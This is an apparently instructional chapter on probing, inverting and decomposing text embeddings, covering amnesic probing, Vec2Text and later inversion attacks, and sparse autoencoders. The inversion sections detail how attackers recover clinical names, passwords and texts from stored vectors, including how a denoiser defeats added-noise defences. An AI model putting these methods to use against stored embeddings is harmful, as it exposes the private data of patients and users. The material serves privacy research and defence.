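A single removal may also leave the property readable in some other direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore train a probe, remove the directions it uses, train another on what remains, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. Before any removal, it was correct about 94 percent of the time. (BERT could see the words it was predicting, which is why this is so high.)

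| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction afterwards | With as many random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

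Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, but removing that information did not make word prediction worse. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that word prediction relies on it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal (0.085). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the results for the two phrase boundaries show that a probe can detect information that word prediction does not use.

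The sixth property, the grammatical link between a word and the word it depends on, shows a limit of the method. Removing it meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and prediction accuracy fell to 7.1 percent. But accuracy also fell to 12.3 percent when 738 random directions were removed, so any effect specific to the grammatical links was hard to detect. The researchers then gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. This fully restored performance for coarse parts of speech but not for the grammatical links, so removing the links must have removed other information too.

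A finding that a model doesn't use a property also applies only to the inputs tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5 percent. Similarly, a property might have no effect on an embedding model's searches across many subjects but still determine how it ranks near-identical leases.

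### What a failed probe shows

If a probe does no better than guessing, the property may be missing from the embeddings, the labels may be unreliable or too few, or the property may be stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read. As an example of the last case, suppose two texts with the property have embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and two texts without it have embeddings $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The two groups have the same average, so a mass-mean probe has no direction to use. No straight line classifies more than three of the four texts correctly, but a probe that squares the coordinates first can classify all four.

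The property also affects the similarity scores in this example. Two texts that both have it or both lack it have a cosine of $-1$, and two that differ in it have a cosine of 0. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information that a probe predicts no better than chance. That is a safe assumption for a linear output layer like the one they studied, but not for cosine similarity, which multiplies two embeddings together.

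Zhang and McCoy found a less extreme case in a trained network. The network read six numbers, compressed them into one vector and wrote them out in reverse order without error, so the vector must have held all six. A linear probe identified the last number every time but the first only 58.7 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the vector with one calculated from their word-and-role formula, the network still wrote out over 99.9 percent of the sequences correctly.

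To argue that a property is absent, a tester should therefore also try a nonlinear probe, see whether its accuracy is still rising as the number of training examples grows, and repeat the training with random labels to check for memorisation. It helps to confirm that the same set-up can find a property the embeddings are known to contain. Even then, the result covers only the probes tried. For the hospital that stores embeddings of patient notes, a failed probe for diagnoses is weak reassurance, because an attacker could use a much more powerful decoder.

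## Reconstructing the input text from its embedding

Inversion tries to recover the whole text, rather than test for one chosen property as a probe does, so it bears directly on what an outside server could learn from the hospital's stored embeddings. Early decoders recovered about half of the words in a passage but no complete passages. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) then introduced Vec2Text, which recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages word for word from the embeddings of GTR-base, a retrieval model.

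### Drafting, embedding and correcting

Given an embedding $e$, inversion looks for the text whose own embedding is most similar to it:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos\big(E(x), e\big).$$

Nobody can try every text, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{143}$ sequences of 32 tokens. Vec2Text narrows the search with two trained networks, an inverter and a corrector:

1. The inverter turns $e$ into a first draft.
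2. The embedding model embeds the draft, which gives a second vector $\hat{e}$.
3. The corrector takes in $e$, $\hat{e}$, the gap $e - \hat{e}$ and the words of the draft, and writes a new draft.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the original experiments.

Morris and colleagues trained the inverter on five million Wikipedia passages and their embeddings. They then ran it on those embeddings and trained the corrector to turn its drafts into the original texts. Neither network requires the embedding model's weights, so API access to the model is enough.

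Suppose that the hidden text is "Ms Okafor must give 45 days' notice" and that embeddings have only three numbers. An invented run might go like this:

| Draft | Embedding of the draft | Gap to the target | Cosine to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms Oakley must give 30 days' notice" | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | (0.00, −0.24, 0.48) | 0.856 |
| "Ms Okafor must give 30 days' notice" | (0.80, 0.48, 0.36) | (0.00, −0.12, 0.12) | 0.986 |
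| "Ms Okafor must give 45 days' notice" | (0.80, 0.36, 0.48) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 1.000 |

The first draft has the right structure but the wrong surname and a more common notice period than the original. The corrector was trained on millions of gaps between embeddings, each paired with the text that closed it, so it can associate this gap with a change of name even if no coordinate represents surnames or days. The first revision narrows the gap, and the second corrects the number of days.

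The method depends on embedding each new draft. In one comparison, a corrector that received the embeddings of its drafts recovered 52.0 percent of the passages exactly after 50 rounds, while one trained without them recovered 4.2 percent. The first draft matters much less. After 20 rounds, the corrector recovered 50.0 percent when it started from 32 random tokens and 51.6 percent when it started from the inverter's draft. To reach 92 percent, Morris and colleagues also used beam search, in which the program keeps several drafts at once, writes several revisions of each and retains those closest to the target. Without beam search, the figure in the same experiment was 40.6 percent.

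### Recovery rates since 2023

The 92 percent figure applies to short passages from the same source as the training texts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Vec2Text recovered 60.9 percent of passages cut to 32 tokens, but only 8.0 percent of passages averaging 81 tokens.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the published GTR-base decoder and recovered 94 percent. They did not train a new one, so their result confirms the original measurement but doesn't show that the training can be reproduced. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, retrained the decoder after finding and fixing an error in the original code, which had left out GTR-base's last layer. Their decoder recovered 75.2 percent, about the same as the 75.8 percent that the original decoder recovered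 under their search settings.

In their reproduction, Seputis and Langerak used an ada-002 decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens because the one for 32-token texts was not available. It recovered 4.8 percent of the 32-token passages, compared with the 60.9 percent Morris and colleagues reported for the specialised decoder. The embedding model was the same in both cases, so a low recovery rate may reflect an unsuitable decoder rather than information missing from the embedding.

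Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text decoders for two newer commercial models as well as GTR-base. They tested each on 800 English texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. These are the percentages recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Text | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
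|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

GTR-base scores far below the 92 percent reported in 2023, but this attack was much weaker because it made at most five corrections and kept only one draft at a time. Elaasar and Lopes also trained their decoders on web passages of up to 128 tokens, whereas a text of 60 to 80 characters has perhaps 15 to 20 tokens. This mismatch in length may have lowered all the rates.

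They trained each decoder only once. Sampling 800 texts gives the 47.4 percent a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and a second training run might shift it further. The lead of text-embedding-3-small on health-related instructions is too large for sampling error to explain, but it could depend on how well this decoder suits each model. The health texts are prompts selected by keyword, not patient records. Many follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to reconstruct.

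### Inversion without a decoder for each model

Vec2Text needs a new decoder for every embedding model. According to *ALGEN* (2025), training one takes one to five million texts with their embeddings. ALGEN reduces this by training a text generator for an embedding model of the attacker's own. It then fits a linear map $W$ from the target model's vectors to the attacker's. If $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the embeddings of the same text from the two models, an ordinary least-squares fit minimises

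$$\sum_i \|W v_i - a_i\|^2.$$

A small number of texts is enough to fit the map, and the generator can then decode $We$ in place of $e$.

Zero-shot methods do not train a decoder for the target model. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), Zero2Text has an ordinary language model write candidate sentences and uses a linear map between two embedding spaces to help score them. The attack updates this map as it embeds more texts with the target model. The method needs query access to that model instead of training data, so someone who holds only a stored vector could not use it.

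ZSInvert, another zero-shot method, searches for tokens that bring a text's embedding closer to the target. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Vec2Text on GTE-base embeddings. The paper measured shared wording with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences that two texts have in common.

| Method | Embeddings given to the method | Average cosine of output and original | BLEU |
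|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Unaltered | 0.921 | 43.9 |
| ZSInvert | With random noise added | 0.964 | 1.0 |

ZSInvert's outputs had a higher average cosine similarity than Vec2Text's but shared almost no word sequences with the originals. Vec2Text's lower average may reflect a mix of many near-perfect outputs and some poor ones. Even so, a text can come very close to a target vector without being the text that produced it, so judging inversion by cosine similarity would overrate ZSInvert.

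### Why random noise is weak protection

A simple defence is to add a random number to each coordinate of the vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues used normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Retrieval quality fell by about 2 percent, while the BLEU score of Vec2Text's outputs fell to 13 percent of its original value.

The geometry explains why the two effects differ so much. In $d = 768$ dimensions, the noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.28, which is large for a vector of length one. But a query's dot product with the vector changes only by the part of the noise that lies along the query, which has a standard deviation of 0.01, too small to change most rankings.

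The same arithmetic suggests that the noise does not destroy much information. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the original down to two equally likely texts whose embeddings are 0.05 apart, and picks the one nearer to the noisy embedding. The choice is wrong only if the noise along the line between them exceeds 0.025, or 2.5 standard deviations, in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.6 percent of the time. Real inversion has far more candidates, but the calculation shows that noise can defeat a decoder while leaving much of the text identifiable.

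Vec2Text's corrector has particular trouble when the embedding service adds fresh noise to every vector. The target contains one sample of noise and the embedding of the draft another, so the gap between them contains both, with a typical length of about 0.39. As the draft improves, the noise makes up more and more of the gap. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap". (An attacker could embed each draft many times and average the results, but the noise in the stolen vector would remain.)

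Their remedy is a network $h$ that removes some of the noise before the inverter or corrector uses a vector. Training it would normally require clean embeddings for comparison, which the attacker doesn't have. They instead minimise a quantity that can be computed from a noisy vector $y$ alone,

$$\|h(y) - y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y) - d\sigma^2,$$

where $\mathrm{div}\,h(y)$ adds up how fast each output number changes with the matching input number. Averaged over the noise, this equals the squared distance between $h(y)$ and the clean vector. A network that changes nothing illustrates the formula. Its first term is 0 and its divergence is $d$, so the total is $d\sigma^2$, which is the average squared length of the noise it failed to remove.

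On GTR-base, the first version of this network reduced the squared error by 29 percent. Wang and colleagues then trained it further together with the inverter, and the full method reached a BLEU score of 48.8, compared with 19.2 for Vec2Text trained directly on noisy vectors and 62.5 for Vec2Text with clean vectors. Two years earlier, Zhuang and colleagues had also trained on noisy vectors and concluded that the defence still worked. The newer result contradicts that conclusion for attackers who know or can estimate the amount of noise.

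### Inversion and adversarial search

Adversarial search has almost the same objective as inversion. If we replace $e$ in the inversion formula with $\bar q$, the mean query embedding that GASLITE targets, we get GASLITE's search, except for the vector lengths when the model scores by dot product.

In inversion, the target embedding came from a real text, so at least one text has a cosine of 1 with it. When an attack targets the mean of many queries, usually no text reaches a cosine of 1, and the search can only get as close as possible. Inversion also has to return the original text, which is nearly always natural language, so it helps the decoder to consider only likely texts, whereas an attacker can use any string.

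Zhuang and colleagues gave the mean embedding of a set of queries to both HotFlip, the token-swapping method, and a Vec2Text decoder for GTR-base. HotFlip produced a string that begins "That drawings promises Key kot iner", with a cosine of 0.96 to the target. Vec2Text produced "when does the 7 episode season of the new two come out", with a cosine of 0.85, which reads like one of the original queries but was not one of them.

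They then added one passage per cluster of training queries to the collection. The table shows the share of new queries for which at least one added passage ranked highly. Indexing the mean vectors without any text again gives an estimate of the upper limit.

| Source of the added items | Number added | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 10 | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Vec2Text | 10 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
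| Mean vectors | 10 | 20.6% | 57.5% |
| Vec2Text | 1,000 | 26.8% | 52.1% |
| Mean vectors | 1,000 | 77.9% | 98.0% |

HotFlip came closer to the target and did better in the top 100, but it took about two hours per passage, so 1,000 passages would have taken 83 days on one processor. The trained decoder took five seconds per passage and, unlike HotFlip, can work through an API. However, requiring natural text may exclude the strings closest to a mean of queries, since those may not be sentences.

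A tester can use HotFlip's string to prove that the model gives a high score to nonsense. The invented question suggests what the region around the target has in common with real text, but it cannot be a record of what someone wrote. A reader who doesn't know where the vector came from could easily mistake it for one.

### How a decoder fills in missing details

A decoder learns which texts are common as well as how to read vectors. When an embedding leaves a detail uncertain, the decoder supplies a likely one. An idealised decoder that reads each coordinate of $e$ with a random error of size $s$ would choose the text $x$ with the highest value of

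$$\log p(x) - \frac{\|e - E(x)\|^2}{2s^2},$$

where $p(x)$ is how probable the text is before the decoder has read the vector. Suppose that leases mention 30 days' notice 20 times as often as 45 days', and that the embeddings of two clauses that differ only in this number are 0.05 apart. When the clause says 45 days and the reading is otherwise accurate, the correct number wins only if $0.05^2/(2s^2)$ exceeds $\ln 20$, or about 3. This requires $s$ to be below 0.02.

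A less precise decoder outputs "30 days" for both clauses. It is correct on every clause that says 30 days, so those successes give no evidence that the embedding records the number. Recovering an unlikely detail is much better evidence that the embedding records that detail.

Vec2Text fills in details and then corrects them over successive drafts. Morris and colleagues inverted the embedding of a sentence about the artist Nabo Gass, who was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first draft gave 11 August 1974 and Erlangen, a well-known German city. The second gave 18 August 1954 and "Egeland", and its cosine similarity to the target embedding was already 0.99. The fourth draft was exact. Stopping at the second draft would have produced a fluent biography with a false birthday and birthplace, and these errors would have been hard to detect from the cosine.

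Names are a good test because a decoder can seldom guess them from the rest of a sentence. On clinical notes in which earlier researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones, Vec2Text recovered 89 percent of full names, compared with 11 percent for the inverter alone. A hospital therefore has good reason to treat such embeddings like the notes themselves. Vec2Text's errors could still look convincing, as when it turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson".

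Passwords give a decoder even less to guess from. Seputis and Langerak used ada-002 to embed 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths, and recovered 36 percent of the easy ones, 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones. The hard ones, which included strings like "5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI", were on average about three times as long as the easy ones. The GTR-base decoder recovered none at any strength. Knowledge of English explains little of the success on random strings, so ada-002's embeddings must contain much of the exact spelling of at least some short inputs.

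Morris and colleagues found that Vec2Text generally recovered frequent words more often than rare ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a method that has no decoder and instead uses gradients to search for the input tokens that produce given internal vectors of a language model. Common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas caused most of its errors, while it recovered names, technical terms and digits more precisely. The study attributes this to the starting vectors of common tokens, which are easy to confuse because they lie close together. The comparison with Vec2Text is indirect, since a language model's internal vectors may hold more detail than a single embedding. Still, it suggests that a decoder's mistakes on rare names can come from the decoder rather than the vector.

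A control experiment can measure how much a decoder contributes on its own. *Rep2Text* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct a text from the internal vector of one token in the language model Mistral-7B. When the researchers paired the vectors with unrelated texts, a score based on the longest shared word sequence fell from 0.474 to 0.076 (out of 1). The decoder's knowledge of language alone therefore explains little of its success. A decoder trained to write the texts with their words in reverse order scored lower than the normal decoder but far higher than the control with unrelated texts, so some of the normal decoder's success depended on familiar word order.

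Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no such control, so their rates reflect both what the embeddings contain and what the decoders learned about typical questions. A tester could separate the two by comparing reconstructions of ordinary sentences with reconstructions of sentences that contain invented names, random numbers or shuffled words. Shuffled sentences are unfamiliar to the embedding model too, so a failure to reconstruct them could come from either the embedding model or the decoder.

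An embedding cannot uniquely identify every possible text beyond a certain length. An embedding of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits, and choosing one token from 30,000 takes about 15 bits. Beyond roughly 1,650 tokens, there are more possible token sequences than possible vectors, so some sequences must share an embedding. Natural texts are a tiny fraction of those sequences, so a decoder could still recover longer ones, but only by relying on what it has learned about which texts are likely.

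### What recovery says about similarity scores

Exact recovery of a text shows that its embedding nearly identifies it among the texts the decoder rates as likely, but gives little information about which parts of the text determine the similarity scores. Zhuang and colleagues found direct evidence of this in several versions of DPR, a retrieval model based on BERT. They measured how often a passage containing the answer to a question ranked in the top 20, and how many passages Vec2Text recovered exactly.

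| Version of DPR | Answer in the top 20 | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| First-token pooling, dot product | 80.0% | 31.9% |
| First-token pooling, cosine | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Mean pooling, cosine | 80.2% | 48.0% |
| First-token pooling, dot product, compressed vectors | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| First-token pooling, dot product, vectors multiplied by −2.6 | 80.0% | 0.0% |

A decoder could recover many more passages from embeddings made with mean pooling than with first-token pooling, but retrieval performance barely changed. The additional detail in the embeddings therefore did little to help the model find answers.

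The last row shows that the opposite inference fails too. Multiplying every vector by −2.6 multiplies every dot product by 6.76, so all rankings stay the same and no information is lost. Recovery fell to zero only because the decoder had been trained on vectors with a different sign and length. Zhuang and colleagues propose keeping the multiplier secret as a defence, but an attacker could estimate its size from the average length of the stored vectors and then try both signs.

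Compression may also protect the text less than reported. Seputis and Langerak stored each coordinate in 8 bits, which cut BLEU on one dataset from 59.1 to 19.0 without changing the retrieval score. But they used the published decoder instead of training one on the compressed vectors.

Vec2Text's near misses can say more about the scores than its exact recoveries. If a draft and the original have embeddings of length one and a cosine of $c$ to each other, then for any query embedding $q$ of length one,

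$$|q \cdot e - q \cdot \hat{e}| \le \|e - \hat{e}\| = \sqrt{2 - 2c}.$$

At $c = 0.99$, the two texts' scores for the same query can differ by at most 0.14. A difference that large can change a ranking, so the false birthday and birthplace in the second draft about Nabo Gass could still affect the results for some queries. A near miss is in effect a ready-made minimal pair, and comparing the two texts' scores on real queries would show whether these facts affect the results.

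The same approach works after a successful inversion. If the hospital's server has kept a note's vector but not the note itself, a decoder can recover the text, and a tester can then edit it and embed it again.

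## Splitting an embedding into labelled features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few dozen directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of thousands. A language model then names each feature based on the texts where it is strongest. A probe, by contrast, tests for a property that somebody chose in advance, and inversion returns a text without showing which parts of it affect the scores. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained some of the first sparse autoencoders for text embeddings, using over 420,000 abstracts from computer science and astronomy.

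### Training the dictionary

The encoder turns an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers into a code $z$ of $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the embedding:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j w_j.$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the feature's activation, or strength, in this text. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

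$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |z_j|.$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. Without this penalty, a network with $m > d$ could copy the embedding exactly without finding any meaningful directions. Many newer versions drop the penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest numbers in the code, setting the rest to zero.

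The method assumes that a model stores many more properties than its vectors have coordinates, but that any one text has only a few of these properties. A code with few active features should then work best when each feature matches one property. Training requires embeddings but no labels.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what the texts have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that names based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow, while names based on texts from the full range of activation strengths can be too vague. They estimated that naming a million features costs about 200 dollars.

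Researchers test a feature's name by giving it to another language model, which uses it to sort texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The texts should be new, since a name can fit the examples it came from by accident. The proportion of activating texts also affects the score. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses four activating texts and ten random ones. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a model that always answers "no" is right 71 percent of the time. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, it would be right half the time.

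Random texts make the test too easy in another way. Suppose a feature is strongest in office leases that require notice. "Office leases" and "notice required" both separate these leases from recipes and football reports, so both names would pass. To tell which is right, the test needs office leases that waive notice and leases on flats that require it.

Some published feature names look doubtful even without a test. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) splits embeddings from the retrieval model BGE. One of the strongest features of a passage about divorce lawyers' fees was named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which mixes two senses of "court". A query about American football activated a feature named "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", words that probably come from the naming procedure rather than the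 texts.

### Decoding the embeddings of a search model

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on embeddings from SimLM, a retrieval model with 768 numbers per embedding. They used the embeddings of 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. Each autoencoder took about six hours to train on one consumer graphics card. They then searched with the reconstructed embeddings instead of the originals.

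| Active features per text (average) | Relative squared error | MRR@10 | Rank correlation with original | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | – | 0.411 | – | – |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.928 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.936 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.949 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.959 | 76.4% |

Always guessing the average embedding would give an error of 1. MRR@10 is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the right passage, counted as zero if the passage is outside the top ten. With 32 features, the correlation over the whole ranked list is 0.928, but MRR@10 falls by a fifth. Users mostly look at the top few results, where small errors in the scores can matter most.

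The last column shows how often a language model could pick out a random passage from among the nine that activate a feature most. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time, and the model succeeded 46 percent of the time when given SimLM's 768 raw coordinates instead of features. Features are much easier to interpret than coordinates, but the settings with the clearest features reproduce the search results worst.

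Park and colleagues also tested the names on six graduate students, using the version with 32 features. Given the names and strengths of a passage's features, the students picked the right passage out of ten 94.3 percent of the time. They also correctly predicted which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher for a query 90 to 94 percent of the time. In a third of these pairs, SimLM had ranked a passage without the answer above the one with it. Picking the more relevant passage would have given the wrong answer for those pairs, but the students were right 92.1 percent of the time.

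The students therefore learned something about the model from the features, but it is less clear that they learned anything from the names. A student could choose the passage that shared more names with the query, which would work even if every name were wrong. Replacing the names with arbitrary codes would show how much the names contribute.

The researchers then used the features instead of words as search terms, with a formula that gives rare features more weight. The search reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, compared with 0.183 for ordinary keyword search, and its index took 1.27 gigabytes instead of 26. Without the extra weight for rare features, the score fell to 0.316. SimLM doesn't apply these weights, so this result is not evidence of how SimLM computes its own scores.

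### Explaining one similarity score

For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune defences near the top and placed the correct passage, which explains that viruses need a living host, outside the top thousand. Park and colleagues attribute this error to a feature named "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle", which the query shares with the wrong passage but not the correct one.

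Their own numbers do not settle it. The wrong passage shares features for pathogens, the immune system and single-celled organisms with the query, and multiplying the listed strengths gives

$$5.19 \times 2.84 + 3.36 \times 2.93 + 1.64 \times 2.93 \approx 29.$$

The right passage shares the features for pathogens and for being alive, which give at least

$$5.19 \times 3.66 + 3.29 \times 4.72 \approx 35.$$

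A feature about definitions appears in the lists for both the query and the wrong passage, but under a different number in each. If it is the same feature, the wrong passage's total rises by about 8. With or without this increase, the totals are too close to explain such different ranks. The listed strengths include the extra weight for rare features, which SimLM does not use, and the list leaves out parts of the score.

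To see which parts, write each embedding as its reconstruction plus a residual, $q = \hat{q} + r_q$ and $d = \hat{d} + r_d$. The score is then

$$q \cdot d = \hat{q} \cdot \hat{d} + \hat{q} \cdot r_d + r_q \cdot \hat{d} + r_q \cdot r_d.$$

Only $\hat{q} \cdot \hat{d}$ consists entirely of what the dictionary captured. Even this term is more than a sum over shared features. Leaving out the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, it equals

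$$\sum_i \sum_j z_i(q)\, z_j(d)\; w_i \cdot w_j,$$

so two different features contribute whenever their directions are not at right angles. In a space of 768 dimensions, 24,576 directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

In an invented example, each embedding has four coordinates. The dictionary has one feature along each of the first three, labelled "leases", "ending a contract" and "landlords and tenants". It has no feature for the fourth coordinate, which is positive for texts that waive notice and negative for texts that require it. The autoencoder keeps the two strongest features of each text.

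| Text | Embedding | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "termination without notice" | (0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Clause that waives notice | (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0, 0.5) |
| Clause that requires notice | (0.8, 0.2, 0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0, −0.4) |

All three embeddings have length one, so the dot products are cosines:

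| Clause | $\hat{q} \cdot \hat{d}$ | $\hat{q} \cdot r_d$ | $r_q \cdot \hat{d}$ | $r_q \cdot r_d$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waives notice | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Requires notice | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

The residual terms supply 0.35 of the first clause's score of 0.84, or 42 percent. The model ranks the right clause first, but the features alone would rank the wrong one first, 0.56 to 0.49. An explanation based on the features would cite leases for both clauses and omit notice. The ranking changes even though the reconstructions keep 74 to 80 percent of each vector's squared length, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee the same ranking.

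One remedy is to train the autoencoder to preserve scores as well as vectors. Kang and colleagues added a loss term that penalises changes in how each query's scores are distributed over its relevant documents. The added term raised the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO from 0.276 to 0.331 when they searched with the sparse codes directly. Reconstructed embeddings reached 0.346, close to the 0.361 of the original embeddings, but the gap was wider on other datasets (0.341 against 0.370). The loss term makes the residual matter less on average, but the residual could still decide the score of a particular pair. Anyone explaining a single score should therefore report all four of its terms along with the features.

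### A vocabulary for keyword search

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained their sparse autoencoders on the token vectors that a retrieval model produces before pooling. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, with 16 active per token, and the training text came from general web pages. To represent a whole text, they add up each feature's activations over the tokens and take the square root. They then rank documents with BM25, a standard keyword formula, using features in place of words:

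$$\sum_{j} w_j(q)\,\mathrm{IDF}(j)\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,w_j(d)}{w_j(d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the query or document, and $\mathrm{IDF}(j)$ is larger for rarer features. The fraction levels off as a feature gets stronger, and the ratio of the document's length $|d|$ to the average length $L$ keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they are long. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control these two effects.

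The researchers tested three retrieval models on BEIR, a collection of 15 retrieval datasets, and two of them on LIMIT, a simple task designed to defeat models that use one vector per text. The BEIR figures are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. The LIMIT figures are the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 20 results.

| Model | BEIR, model's own scoring | BEIR, features with BM25 | LIMIT, own scoring | LIMIT, features with BM25 |
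|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 85.7% | 83.2% |

GTE-ModernColBERT compares texts token by token, without a pooling step that would lose information. BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419 on BEIR and 94.9 percent on LIMIT. Features from BERT, which has no retrieval training, scored only 0.245 on BEIR, so most of the features' usefulness comes from retrieval training.

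The small gain for the Nomic model depends on tuning BM25 for each dataset. On the 14 datasets with untuned results, the features averaged 0.527 and the model's own cosine scores averaged 0.530. Contriever's gains are much larger, especially on LIMIT. Clavié and colleagues take these gains as evidence that single-vector models are limited by how they score texts, but their method replaces the pooling as well as the scoring. The results show that Contriever's token vectors contain details that its cosine scores miss, but not whether those details survive in the pooled embedding. An autoencoder trained on the pooled embedding itself would be a better test of that.

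To see what the features represent, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro sort them into three types. More than half were broad topics, such as ancient history, and about a third were single words, such as "bridge". About a tenth were narrow meanings, such as buying, which covers both "buy" and "purchase". The researchers agreed with all 500 of the decisions they reviewed. This agreement supports the proportions but does not test whether a feature's name predicts which new texts activate it.

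### Does a model have one true set of features?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the features a model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be split further. The paper compares dictionaries of different sizes for the language model GPT-2 and finds that the smaller ones are incomplete, because they lack information that larger ones contain.

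Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose texts describe shapes in three colours and three forms. A dictionary with six features can represent each colour and form separately, activating two features per text, while one with nine can represent each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" is not a basic unit. In GPT-2, the researchers split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

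Repeating the training can also produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. For the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of their features. A good name is not evidence that a feature will reappear. One feature, named for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 on the naming test but had no close match in the other run.

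Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. The unstable features spanned much the same region of the space in every run, so the runs seem to divide one region differently rather than find unrelated things. The researchers then pooled features from several runs and kept the most stable, building a dictionary that reconstructed the vectors about as well as an ordinary one.

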